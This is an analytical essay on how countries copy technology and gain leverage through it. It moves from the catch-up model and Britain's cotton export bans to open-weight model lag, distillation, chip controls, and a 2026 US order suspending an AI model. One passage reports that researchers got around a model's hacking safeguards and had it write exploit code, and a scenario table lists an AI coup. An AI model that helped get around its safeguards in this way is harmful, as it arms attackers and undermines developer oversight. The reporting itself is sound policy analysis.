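*T* is the leader's level of technology, *A* is the follower's, and *g* is the follower's growth rate. The speed of copying, *c*, depends on how well educated the follower's people are. If *c* is 5%, a follower at half the leader's level improves by 5% a year. Its growth slows as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. Eventually it grows only as fast as the leader, and the table shows the size of the gap at that point.

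| Leader's growth rate | Speed of copying (*c*) | Follower's level relative to leader | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 71% | 17 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 56% | 29 |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 11 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 20% | 16 |

Slowing the copying widens a leader's lead in both years and capability. If the leader instead speeds up its own progress, the follower ends up fewer years behind but much less capable relative to the leader.

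In this model, a follower that only copies never takes the lead. Catching up isn't automatic either. Many poor countries had plenty to copy throughout the twentieth century and still fell further behind. In 1986 the economist Moses Abramovitz attributed this to differences in "social capability", such as schooling and the quality of institutions.

### Britain's ban on exporting workers and machines

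From 1719 it was a crime in Britain to recruit certain skilled workers for foreign employers. A worker abroad who did not come home within six months of an official order lost the right to inherit property in Britain. Parliament extended the law to cotton workers in 1750 and set the fine at £500 for each worker recruited, more than twenty years' pay for a Lancashire weaver. In 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth, and in 1781 it extended the ban to drawings and models.

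Samuel Slater got around these laws by carrying the designs in his head. He had been an apprentice at a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, and in 1789, aged 21, he sailed to New York, reportedly posing as a farm labourer. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought local copies of British machines that nobody could get to work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning yarn.

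Others smuggled the machines. Around 1798 Lieven Bauwens, a businessman from French-ruled Ghent, shipped parts of spinning mules out of Britain and hired English workers to assemble and run them. Customs officers had trouble recognising a machine when its parts travelled in separate crates. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), a study of how Britain enforced the laws, the historian David Jeremy found that they were widely evaded.

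France still had far fewer machines than Britain. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015, draft) cites estimates that in 1790 France had 900 spinning jennies, an early type of spinning machine, and Britain had 18,000. When Napoleon began his blockade of British goods in 1806, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. French manufacturers had blueprints and the help of some English and Irish engineers, but they lacked workers with years of practice. Two British manufacturers had predicted this in 1786, writing that even if foreigners got the machines, Britain's experience in using them would be enough of an advantage.

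It is hard to tell how much of the French delay the bans caused. In *Testing the infant-industry argument*, a summary of Juhász's work for the American Economic Association, Smith (2018) writes that Britain mostly succeeded in keeping its engineers and skilled workers at home. But the economic historian Robert Allen argues that jennies were less profitable in France because wages there were lower, so French firms might have been slow to buy them even without a ban. Revolution and war also disrupted French industry.

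Parliament legalised the emigration of skilled workers in 1824 and the export of textile machinery in 1843. British machine makers had lobbied for the change because they were losing foreign customers to new competitors in Belgium, France and elsewhere, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban. Britain still dominated world cotton exports until the First World War, even though its machine makers were by then equipping mills in many other countries. The bans probably delayed France somewhat, but they didn't stop countries that were determined to copy the technology, and Britain's lead didn't depend on them.

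### How a blockade helped French mills

Napoleon's blockade protected French spinners from British competition, which the British bans could not have done. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the blockade as a natural experiment. Smugglers kept bringing British yarn into France, but the usual routes to northern France closed, so goods had to travel through Germany or southern Europe. Routes to southern France changed much less. Trade costs therefore rose steeply in some regions and only slightly in others, for reasons unrelated to how suitable each region was for spinning.

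Regions where trade costs rose more added more mechanised spinning. In the 2015 draft, a region at the 75th percentile of the rise added more spindles than one at the 25th, and the difference was about as many spindles as the average region had when the blockade ended. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more by 1840 and five or six by 1887. Industrial output per head was also higher in these regions up to the second half of the century, but not later.

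Because Juhász compares regions with each other, some of the north's gain could have come at the expense of the south, where spinning declined in the long run. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so its mills may have needed continued protection at home. But French cotton exports grew substantially, in absolute terms and relative to Britain's, which would have been difficult if the industry were still uncompetitive.

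A leader that wants to hold others back can thus withhold too much. Refusing to sell machines deprives foreign manufacturers of something they need, but if the leader also refuses to sell yarn, they lose their strongest competitor and gain time to learn. According to Smith, Juhász warns against applying the result directly to the present, since multinational firms can now move technology and skilled people between countries much more easily.

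### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Guarding an invention brings a country little if its power depends on how widely it uses the invention. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this has been true of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. In his theory, a country pulls ahead over several decades by spreading such a technology through its whole economy. To do that, it needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

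Ding argues that Britain rose because its many skilled mechanics spread machinery through one trade after another. France had excellent scientists but too few people to install and adapt machines. Ding rejects the view that leading sectors decide which countries become powerful. George Modelski and William Thompson set out a version of this view in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). They argue that the first country to dominate a new, fast-growing industry earns unusually high profits, which help pay for influence abroad. On this view, Britain rose through cotton and iron, but cotton alone was too small a part of the economy to explain Britain's growth.

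Germany is a harder case for the leading-sector view. By 1914 it dominated synthetic dyes and was among the leaders in electrical equipment, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding credits machine tools, which let American factories produce interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges also trained many mechanical engineers to a common standard. Japan also fell short after taking the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the late twentieth century. Many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs, but American firms adopted computers more widely and American universities trained far more software engineers.

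The theory fits these cases well, but there are only a few of them, and the decisive technology is easier to identify in hindsight. Japan's growth also slowed because of a property crash and an ageing population. Both views describe a source of leverage, since wide use of a technology enlarges an economy and dominance of one sector can create a chokepoint. AI might also weaken Ding's mechanism by doing some of the engineering work needed for its own spread.

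People who accept that diffusion matters most can still disagree about which country is better at it. Ding thinks the United States is, because many more of its universities train capable AI engineers. But the experts consulted for *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) thought China would probably not make the major breakthroughs but might do better at building AI into its workplaces and weapons. China's record with robots is ambiguous, since it has a great many but fewer per factory worker than the United States.

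AI may take a long time to spread anywhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI models from the slower work of building products, adopting them and reorganising firms around them. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners just replaced a central steam engine with a central motor. Large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, after firms had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

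They wrote before AI agents could do much of the work that agents do now, and firms can adopt software without rebuilding their factories. Still, the surveys from 2026 support their view so far, since most firms report no effect on profits or staffing. If a country's firms need ten years to reorganise, having the best model three months before a rival does little for its economy. A short lead could matter much more in hacking, or in AI research itself, where the developers are also the first users.

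### How far behind open-weight models are

A country that can't build a frontier model can download an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes each major open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

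Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its files in November. The lag then grew by a day every day, as it does until someone releases a better open-weight model. The lag at release shows no obvious trend towards getting shorter. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

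Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind at hacking and related skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune models to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models will do on unfamiliar work.

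Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months, which means the closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The maximum task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in under a year. However, growth that comes from copying usually slows before the copier catches up, as in Nelson and Phelps's equation.

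For most paid work, a country using open-weight models is thus less than a year behind, and foreign companies can't take away the files it has already downloaded. This limits the leverage a leading country can get by threatening to cut off access to its models, unless its newest models are much more useful than last year's.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also use distillation to copy some of a closed model's abilities without having its files. The developer asks a strong model questions and trains a weaker model on the useful answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that mention distillation. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University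 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms, attributing over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. All of these counts are allegations by a competitor of the companies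 accused.

The American government has taken up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House issued a memo on the subject in April. CyberScoop reports that three agencies followed in September with an advisory describing distillation as a critical part of China's AI policy. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-run Global Times that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said American companies distil models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

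The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* is a newsletter article on an earlier Moonshot model that ranked third on a widely used index. It argues that distillation can have contributed at most a fairly small amount to a model that good.

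It is hard to judge from the volume of exchanges how much distillation helped. If each of Moonshot's alleged exchanges with Claude contained 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the total would be 17 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 900 times as many. But a small amount of excellent material can make a big difference late in training, when a model learns to write code or carry out long tasks. SCSP cautions that when the gap in test scores shrinks, it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much is due to distillation and how much to China's own progress. The gap also hasn't shrunk steadily. On Epoch AI's index, it fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025.

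Even successful distillation leaves a developer dependent on someone else's advances. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Distillation also can't reproduce everything the teacher model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

### Controls on chips and AI technology

A government that can't stop people copying models can try to limit their access to the chips they need. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

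Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This would have a noticeable but limited effect on the lag. If Moonshot were the only developer of good open-weight models and kept launching them about two months behind, its average lag would rise from about five months to eight.

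Chips matter more for automated labour than the lag in models suggests, because every copy of a model needs computing power to run. As of May 2025, the United States had five times as much computing power in GPU clusters as China. If both countries used all their clusters to run the same model, the United States would have five times as many machine workers.

Distillation weakens chip controls, since a developer can use an American model's answers to save some of its own computing power. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that they also limit distillation, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. Both effects can be real, in which case the controls slow Chinese developers, but by less than they would if those developers couldn't use American models.

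The controls could also help Chinese chipmakers in the way the blockade helped French mills. American chips compete with theirs, as British yarn competed with French yarn. Chinese AI companies need American chips as equipment, like British spinning mules, but if those chips are scarce, they have to buy Chinese ones, which gives the chipmakers revenue and practice. The controls may therefore widen the American lead for some years and narrow it later. How soon that happens depends on whether China can replace the foreign lithography machines it can't buy, which are much harder to copy than anything in a cotton mill.

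China has also begun to guard its own technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running restricted models abroad but not offering them to foreigners through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

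Those exemptions leave open the easiest way for other countries to get Chinese AI. If China closed it, countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models could keep the versions they had, but these would soon become outdated. The best alternative in December 2026, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind.

### Whether a few countries can keep control

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes eight possible futures in which someone develops, or comes close to developing, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It treats the number of developers as a crucial influence on the outcome.

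| Result | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains | Democracies cooperate and keep rivals from catching up | The United States dominates |
| Its rivals gain | China matches the United States in a new cold war | China dominates |
| Both lose power | Powerful AI spreads to many firms and groups | An AI coup |
| Development stops | A treaty, which both sides partly evade | War |

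Pavel and colleagues chose these illustrative scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood. Each column contains all four results, so the number of developers can't determine the winner by itself. In the first column, the United States gains if its allies help it restrict chips and its firms adopt AI quickly. It loses its edge if China develops equivalent AI despite the restrictions.

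Whether the world enters a new cold war or AI spreads to many groups depends largely on the cost of development. Building a frontier model is still so expensive that the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, as in the cold war scenario. Open-weight releases widen access, but only to models that are a few months old and only for people with enough compute to run them. Pavel and colleagues are unsure whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, because a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

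Their view of what governments can control also changed. In 2023 they wrote that AI lacked obvious inputs to regulate, since data and computing power were widely available. By 2025 they saw advanced chips as a way to limit AI development to a few actors. They add that the US government would need its allies' help, because it doesn't control the whole chip supply chain.

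## Dependence on machine labour rented from abroad

A country that can't build a frontier model, and lacks the chips to run a copied one for its whole economy, can rent machine labour from a foreign company over the internet. Both sides gain from this trade, but the company may find another customer much more easily than the country can find another supplier.

### Trade that one side needs more

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of imbalance to explain how Nazi Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours. During the 1930s Germany bought more and more of south-eastern Europe's crops and minerals, and sellers hit by the Depression welcomed the business. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. If the trade had stopped, Germany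 would have had to buy some tobacco elsewhere, while Bulgaria would have had to find new customers for most of its exports.

Hirschman argued that trade can be politically harmful even when both sides choose it. As a remedy, he proposed that countries hand some of their control over trade to an international body.

Bulgaria depended on Germany as a buyer, whereas a country that rents AI depends on a seller. But losing a buyer can also cut a country off from its imports, because it needs export earnings to pay for them.

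### What a cut-off would cost

Clayton and colleagues, whose account of leverage began with the outside option, also give a formula for what a country loses when a foreign power cuts off some of its inputs:

*loss* = β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the inputs it would lose. σ measures how easily the country can replace them with other inputs. If one input's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers use σ% less of it relative to the other. β measures how much output depends on the total quantity of inputs. If β is 0.8, a country with 10% less of every input produces about 8% less.

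The formula gives the fall in the natural logarithm of consumption. The percentage fall can be calculated from the fraction of consumption that remains, which is (1 − Ω) raised to the power β/(σ − 1). The table uses a β of 0.8.

| Share of spending cut off (Ω) | Fall in consumption if inputs are hard to replace (σ = 2) | Fall in consumption if they are easier to replace (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
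| 30% | 25% | 7% |
| 60% | 52% | 17% |

Each percentage is also the most that the supplier could extract by threatening a cut-off. Other things equal, large economies would lose less because they buy more of their inputs at home. The formula works only if σ is above 1, because at 1 or below the country can't produce anything once it loses a single input.

Hiring foreign AI in place of local workers raises Ω, because money that used to pay wages at home now buys an input from abroad. It can also lower σ over time. A bank that replaced its clerks last year could probably rehire many of them, but ten years later they will have retired or changed trades, and nobody will have trained successors. In the table's safest case, 5% of a country's spending goes to foreign inputs that are easy to replace, and its possible loss is 1% of consumption. If that share rises to 30% and the inputs become hard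 to replace, the possible loss rises to 25%.

### Cheap services that are hard to replace

A country's spending on AI can understate its dependence. Suppose clerks account for 20% of a firm's costs, and a foreign AI provider does their work for a quarter of the price. The firm now spends about 6% of its smaller budget on AI. If the provider cuts it off, the firm has nobody to do work that used to take a fifth of its budget.

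Clayton and colleagues have a second formula for services that take little of a country's spending but support almost everything else, such as payment systems:

*loss* = β × γ × 1/(σₛ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ωₛ))

Here γ is the share of spending that goes to the service across all providers, Ωₛ is the share of that service the foreign power controls, and σₛ is how easily one provider's service can replace another's. Suppose a country spends 5% of its budget on AI and AI providers are hard to swap (σₛ = 1.5). With β still at 0.8, the loss depends on the foreign power's share of supply as follows.

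| Share of supply the foreign power controls | Fall in consumption after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 85% | 14% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 31% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the bottom rows are too pessimistic for any country today. The formula treats the service as indispensable, so a country that lost all of it would produce nothing. But every economy functioned without AI agents a few years ago. The high figures become plausible only after people have forgotten how to do the work.

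### Why the last few per cent of supply matter most

In this example, the foreign power gains very little from its first ten points of market share, while going from 85% to 95% adds seven percentage points to the customer's loss and cuts the customer's alternatives from 15% of the market to 5%. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a target facing 95% control must accept almost any terms, and that at 85% the dominant power's leverage "dissipates rapidly". Their formula implies a gentler decline, since the loss at 85% is still about two-thirds of the loss at 95%.

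The steepest drop in leverage comes when a first serious rival appears. If a competitor grows from 1% of supply to 10%, the logarithm in the formula falls by half, from 4.6 to 2.3. Growing further to 19% lowers it only to 1.7. Russia, for example, developed its own payment system after annexing Crimea in 2014 and connected it to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think these alternatives help explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

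A dominant supplier therefore has a reason beyond sales to keep its rival's product unattractive. *The Great Game* (2026), in which the same economists model two great powers competing for influence, applies this to semiconductors. American chipmakers profit from selling to China, but Chinese companies use the chips to build AI that other countries could switch to if Washington cut off their access to American AI. The motive to hold the rival back is stronger when the two powers' products are closer substitutes. A country that buys from both powers can benefit from their competition because each gives it an alternative to the other.

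That fallback is less secure if many countries need it at once. The formulas describe a customer too small to affect world prices. If the United States cut off dozens of countries together, they would all look for the same replacement, and Chinese companies, which have far less computing power than American ones, might not be able to serve them.

### Credible threats and the case for restraint

A supplier that carries out a threat loses sales, so a customer may reasonably doubt the threat. Clayton and colleagues point out that a great power makes threats to many countries over many years. If it backs down once, others will expect it to back down again, which gives it a reason to accept a loss now. An AI supplier may also lose less than most exporters because, while chips are scarce, it can stop serving one country and sell the same computing time to another.

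A government can make a stronger threat by combining several. If it controls AI, advanced chips and access to dollar payments, it can threaten to withdraw all three over a single dispute. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, models such joint threats and defines an input as strategic if it is widely used, adds a lot of value for the buyer and has poor substitutes. Most AI services still have adequate substitutes.

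A supplier that demands too much from its customers can lose its leverage over them. Suppose it has 20 customer countries and demands concessions worth 3 from each, or 60 in total. If it demands 10 instead and 15 of them build alternatives, it gets only 50 from the remaining five and has fewer customers to press next time. The shared system can also become less useful as countries leave, which leads more to leave, until even the supplier is worse off.

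The supplier may therefore gain by limiting its own demands, but only if customers believe the limits will last once they are dependent on it. Clayton and colleagues see the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind. The United States gave up some freedom to coerce, and other countries stayed in an economic system it dominated. Countries that rent AI have no comparable assurance.

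Economists find it hard to measure this kind of leverage because the most effective threats never have to be carried out. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure. Western firms mostly reported complying when Washington told them to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by spending more on their own research. Clayton and colleagues had earlier estimated, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), that American power relied on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing.

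### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off access to AI. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

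The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available to everyone. Winter-Levy's Carnegie Endowment article, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), correctly reports that Washington told Anthropic to end "all foreign access", but leaves out the effect on American users.

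The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that the American government could not withdraw.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everybody, Americans included, and used export controls because they were the tool it had. An official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If Transformer is right, the order was an improvised safety measure that was not aimed at foreigners in particular. No published account describes Washington demanding anything from a foreign government in return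 for access, so the episode shows that the United States can cut other countries off, but not that it can win concessions by threatening to do so.

Anthropic was the one that changed its behaviour. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised to expand the government's early access to new models and to provide significant computing power for testing, though some of this continued existing work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. Foreign organisations that used Mythos 5 had to wait longer because the government at first approved its return only for some American organisations.

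On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The government had requested this but not ordered it, and OpenAI told the government who the partners were. The administration approved a general release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the timing supports its argument.

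Foreign customers probably lost little. They had used Fable 5 for only three days, could still use Anthropic's previous models, and got the new one back within three weeks. In the formula, σ was high. Losing every American model after relying on them for ten years would do far more harm.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not the model's files, so it isn't clear that Anthropic has exported anything. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, though it could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written three days after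 the order, found the government's authority plausible. At least one company has sued.

A defeat in court would make formal cut-offs harder, but OpenAI's case suggests that Washington can get much of what it wants by asking. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for new models and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

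### How other governments responded

Some leaders tried to secure access. At the G7 meeting in Evian on 17 June, French president Emmanuel Macron led talks with other leaders and technology executives on supplying the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Such an arrangement could make supply more reliable for the countries included, but they would still depend on Washington to keep them in it.

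Others wanted to depend less on the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, published in Fortune. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. His colleague Alexandra Geese concluded that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy", The Edge Singapore reports. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated the matter as a defence issue because the best models are now used in drones and cyber security.

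On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed the EU's main plan, a set of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission estimated total investment at €422 billion over a decade but hadn't settled who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, Nolan reports, and the other 90% would stay open to all suppliers. Europe gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the EU, so a plan on that scale would leave it dependent for many years.

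Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that the order might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to rely less on American AI later. Clayton and colleagues' theory predicts the same. The early reactions were mostly speeches, though, and to reduce its dependence a country would have to spend on chips, electricity and engineers.

### Chinese models in American companies

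American companies have also come to depend on foreign AI, but on models that their makers can't switch off. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

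The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

Beijing could withhold only new versions of a model, because the companies already have the files. By the time the old versions fell behind, the companies could have switched to an American open model. Beijing would therefore have less leverage than a low σ normally gives a supplier, even if the model took years to remove and so was hard to replace. A hidden flaw in the files would be a different danger, closer to sabotage than to a threat to withhold supply.

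The location of the computers matters as much as the openness of the model. If a European hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model in an American company's data centre, the Chinese government can't cut off its access, but the American government still could. If the hospital runs the same model on its own machines, neither government can shut it off remotely, though the hospital will eventually need new chips.

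### Renting, refusing or building

A government worried about dependence could keep foreign AI out, but Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has warned that this may harm a country more than dependence would. He could be right if, for example, a country's income would be 100 without foreign AI and 120 with it. If the country adopted the AI and then lost it, income would fall to 90, because some of the old skills would have gone.

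Refusing costs the country 20 every year, even if nobody would ever have threatened it. If the only danger were a cut-off for reasons unrelated to the customer, like the one in June, the country would do better by renting unless it expected to be without the AI more than two-thirds of the time. But a supplier that wanted concessions could demand up to 30, the difference between 120 and 90. Conceding all 30 would leave the country worse off than if it had never adopted the AI. Leicht's warning therefore holds only if the supplier is restrained or has competitors.

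Now suppose the country also keeps a weaker model running on computers at home. The model costs 3 a year to maintain and would give the country a gross income of 112 if the foreign supplier cut off access. After paying for maintenance, the country has 117 in normal times and 109 after a cut-off, so the most the supplier can extract falls from 30 to 8. Even if the country concedes all 8, it does better than it would by refusing foreign AI. A domestic model can therefore be worth having even if few people use it while the foreign one is available.

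This is the strongest argument for what governments call sovereign AI, meaning models, computers and data under their own control. Governments can pursue it without matching the best American systems. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and she questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. According to The Decoder, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy also argued that digital sovereignty doesn't mean self-sufficiency. Clayton and colleagues' estimates for trade and finance similarly suggest that countries could gain much of the available security by diversifying a few key sectors.

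The fallback has to work on the day the country needs it. A model not yet connected to hospital records or tax systems would take months to put into service, and a few data centres built for research couldn't take over the work of a whole economy. Governments may therefore get more protection from spare computing power and regular practice at switching than from training a national model. They could download an open-weight model instead, as long as someone keeps releasing good ones.

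How good the fallback must be depends on the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". A cheap fallback is enough for most purposes while open-weight models stay only a few months behind. It is not enough if only the newest models can do certain jobs, such as defending a power grid against other AI systems. France's Mistral, the EU's most credible AI developer, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors in June, and its models lagged behind American ones. A middle-sized country that needed frontier performance would probably have to pool money and computing power with others, or control something the AI supplier needed.

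## What other countries can withhold, and when withholding has worked

No country makes everything needed for frontier AI. American companies have the best models, but a Dutch company builds the machines that print the chips, Taiwanese factories make most of the chips, and Chinese refineries supply metals for the motors in robots. Governments without a frontier model could threaten to withhold these goods. Southern planters tried this with cotton in 1861, Arab governments with oil in 1973, and China with rare earths in 2025. The planters failed, while the Arab governments and China got part of what they wanted.

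### The supply chain behind automated labour

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages of the chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A single supplier gives 10,000, two equal suppliers give 5,000 and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

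| Stage | Largest supplier's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | One company, 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies together, 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 10,000 |

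*The index counts countries for minerals and companies for everything else.*

The figure for models comes from a single platform that passes users' requests to many companies, so it is only a rough guide. If the index counts countries rather than companies, frontier model development scores about 5,500, because nearly all of it happens in the United States and China.

The Dutch company ASML's best machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to chips on sale. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had a prototype that produced the light but had not made working chips. People close to the project expected working chips in 2030, two years after the official target. But the Netherlands can't freely decide whether to withhold these machines. ASML gets its mirrors from Germany and its light sources from California,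 and American pressure helped persuade the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China from 2019.

Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced logic chips, according to a widely repeated count from 2021. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has since opened a factory in Arizona. It announced the factory in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, and a company without TSMC's experience would need longer to do the same.

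AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make in quantity. If South Korea stopped exporting it, American buyers would still have Micron, but Micron couldn't replace the lost supply quickly. It broke ground on a memory factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected the first output in 2027.

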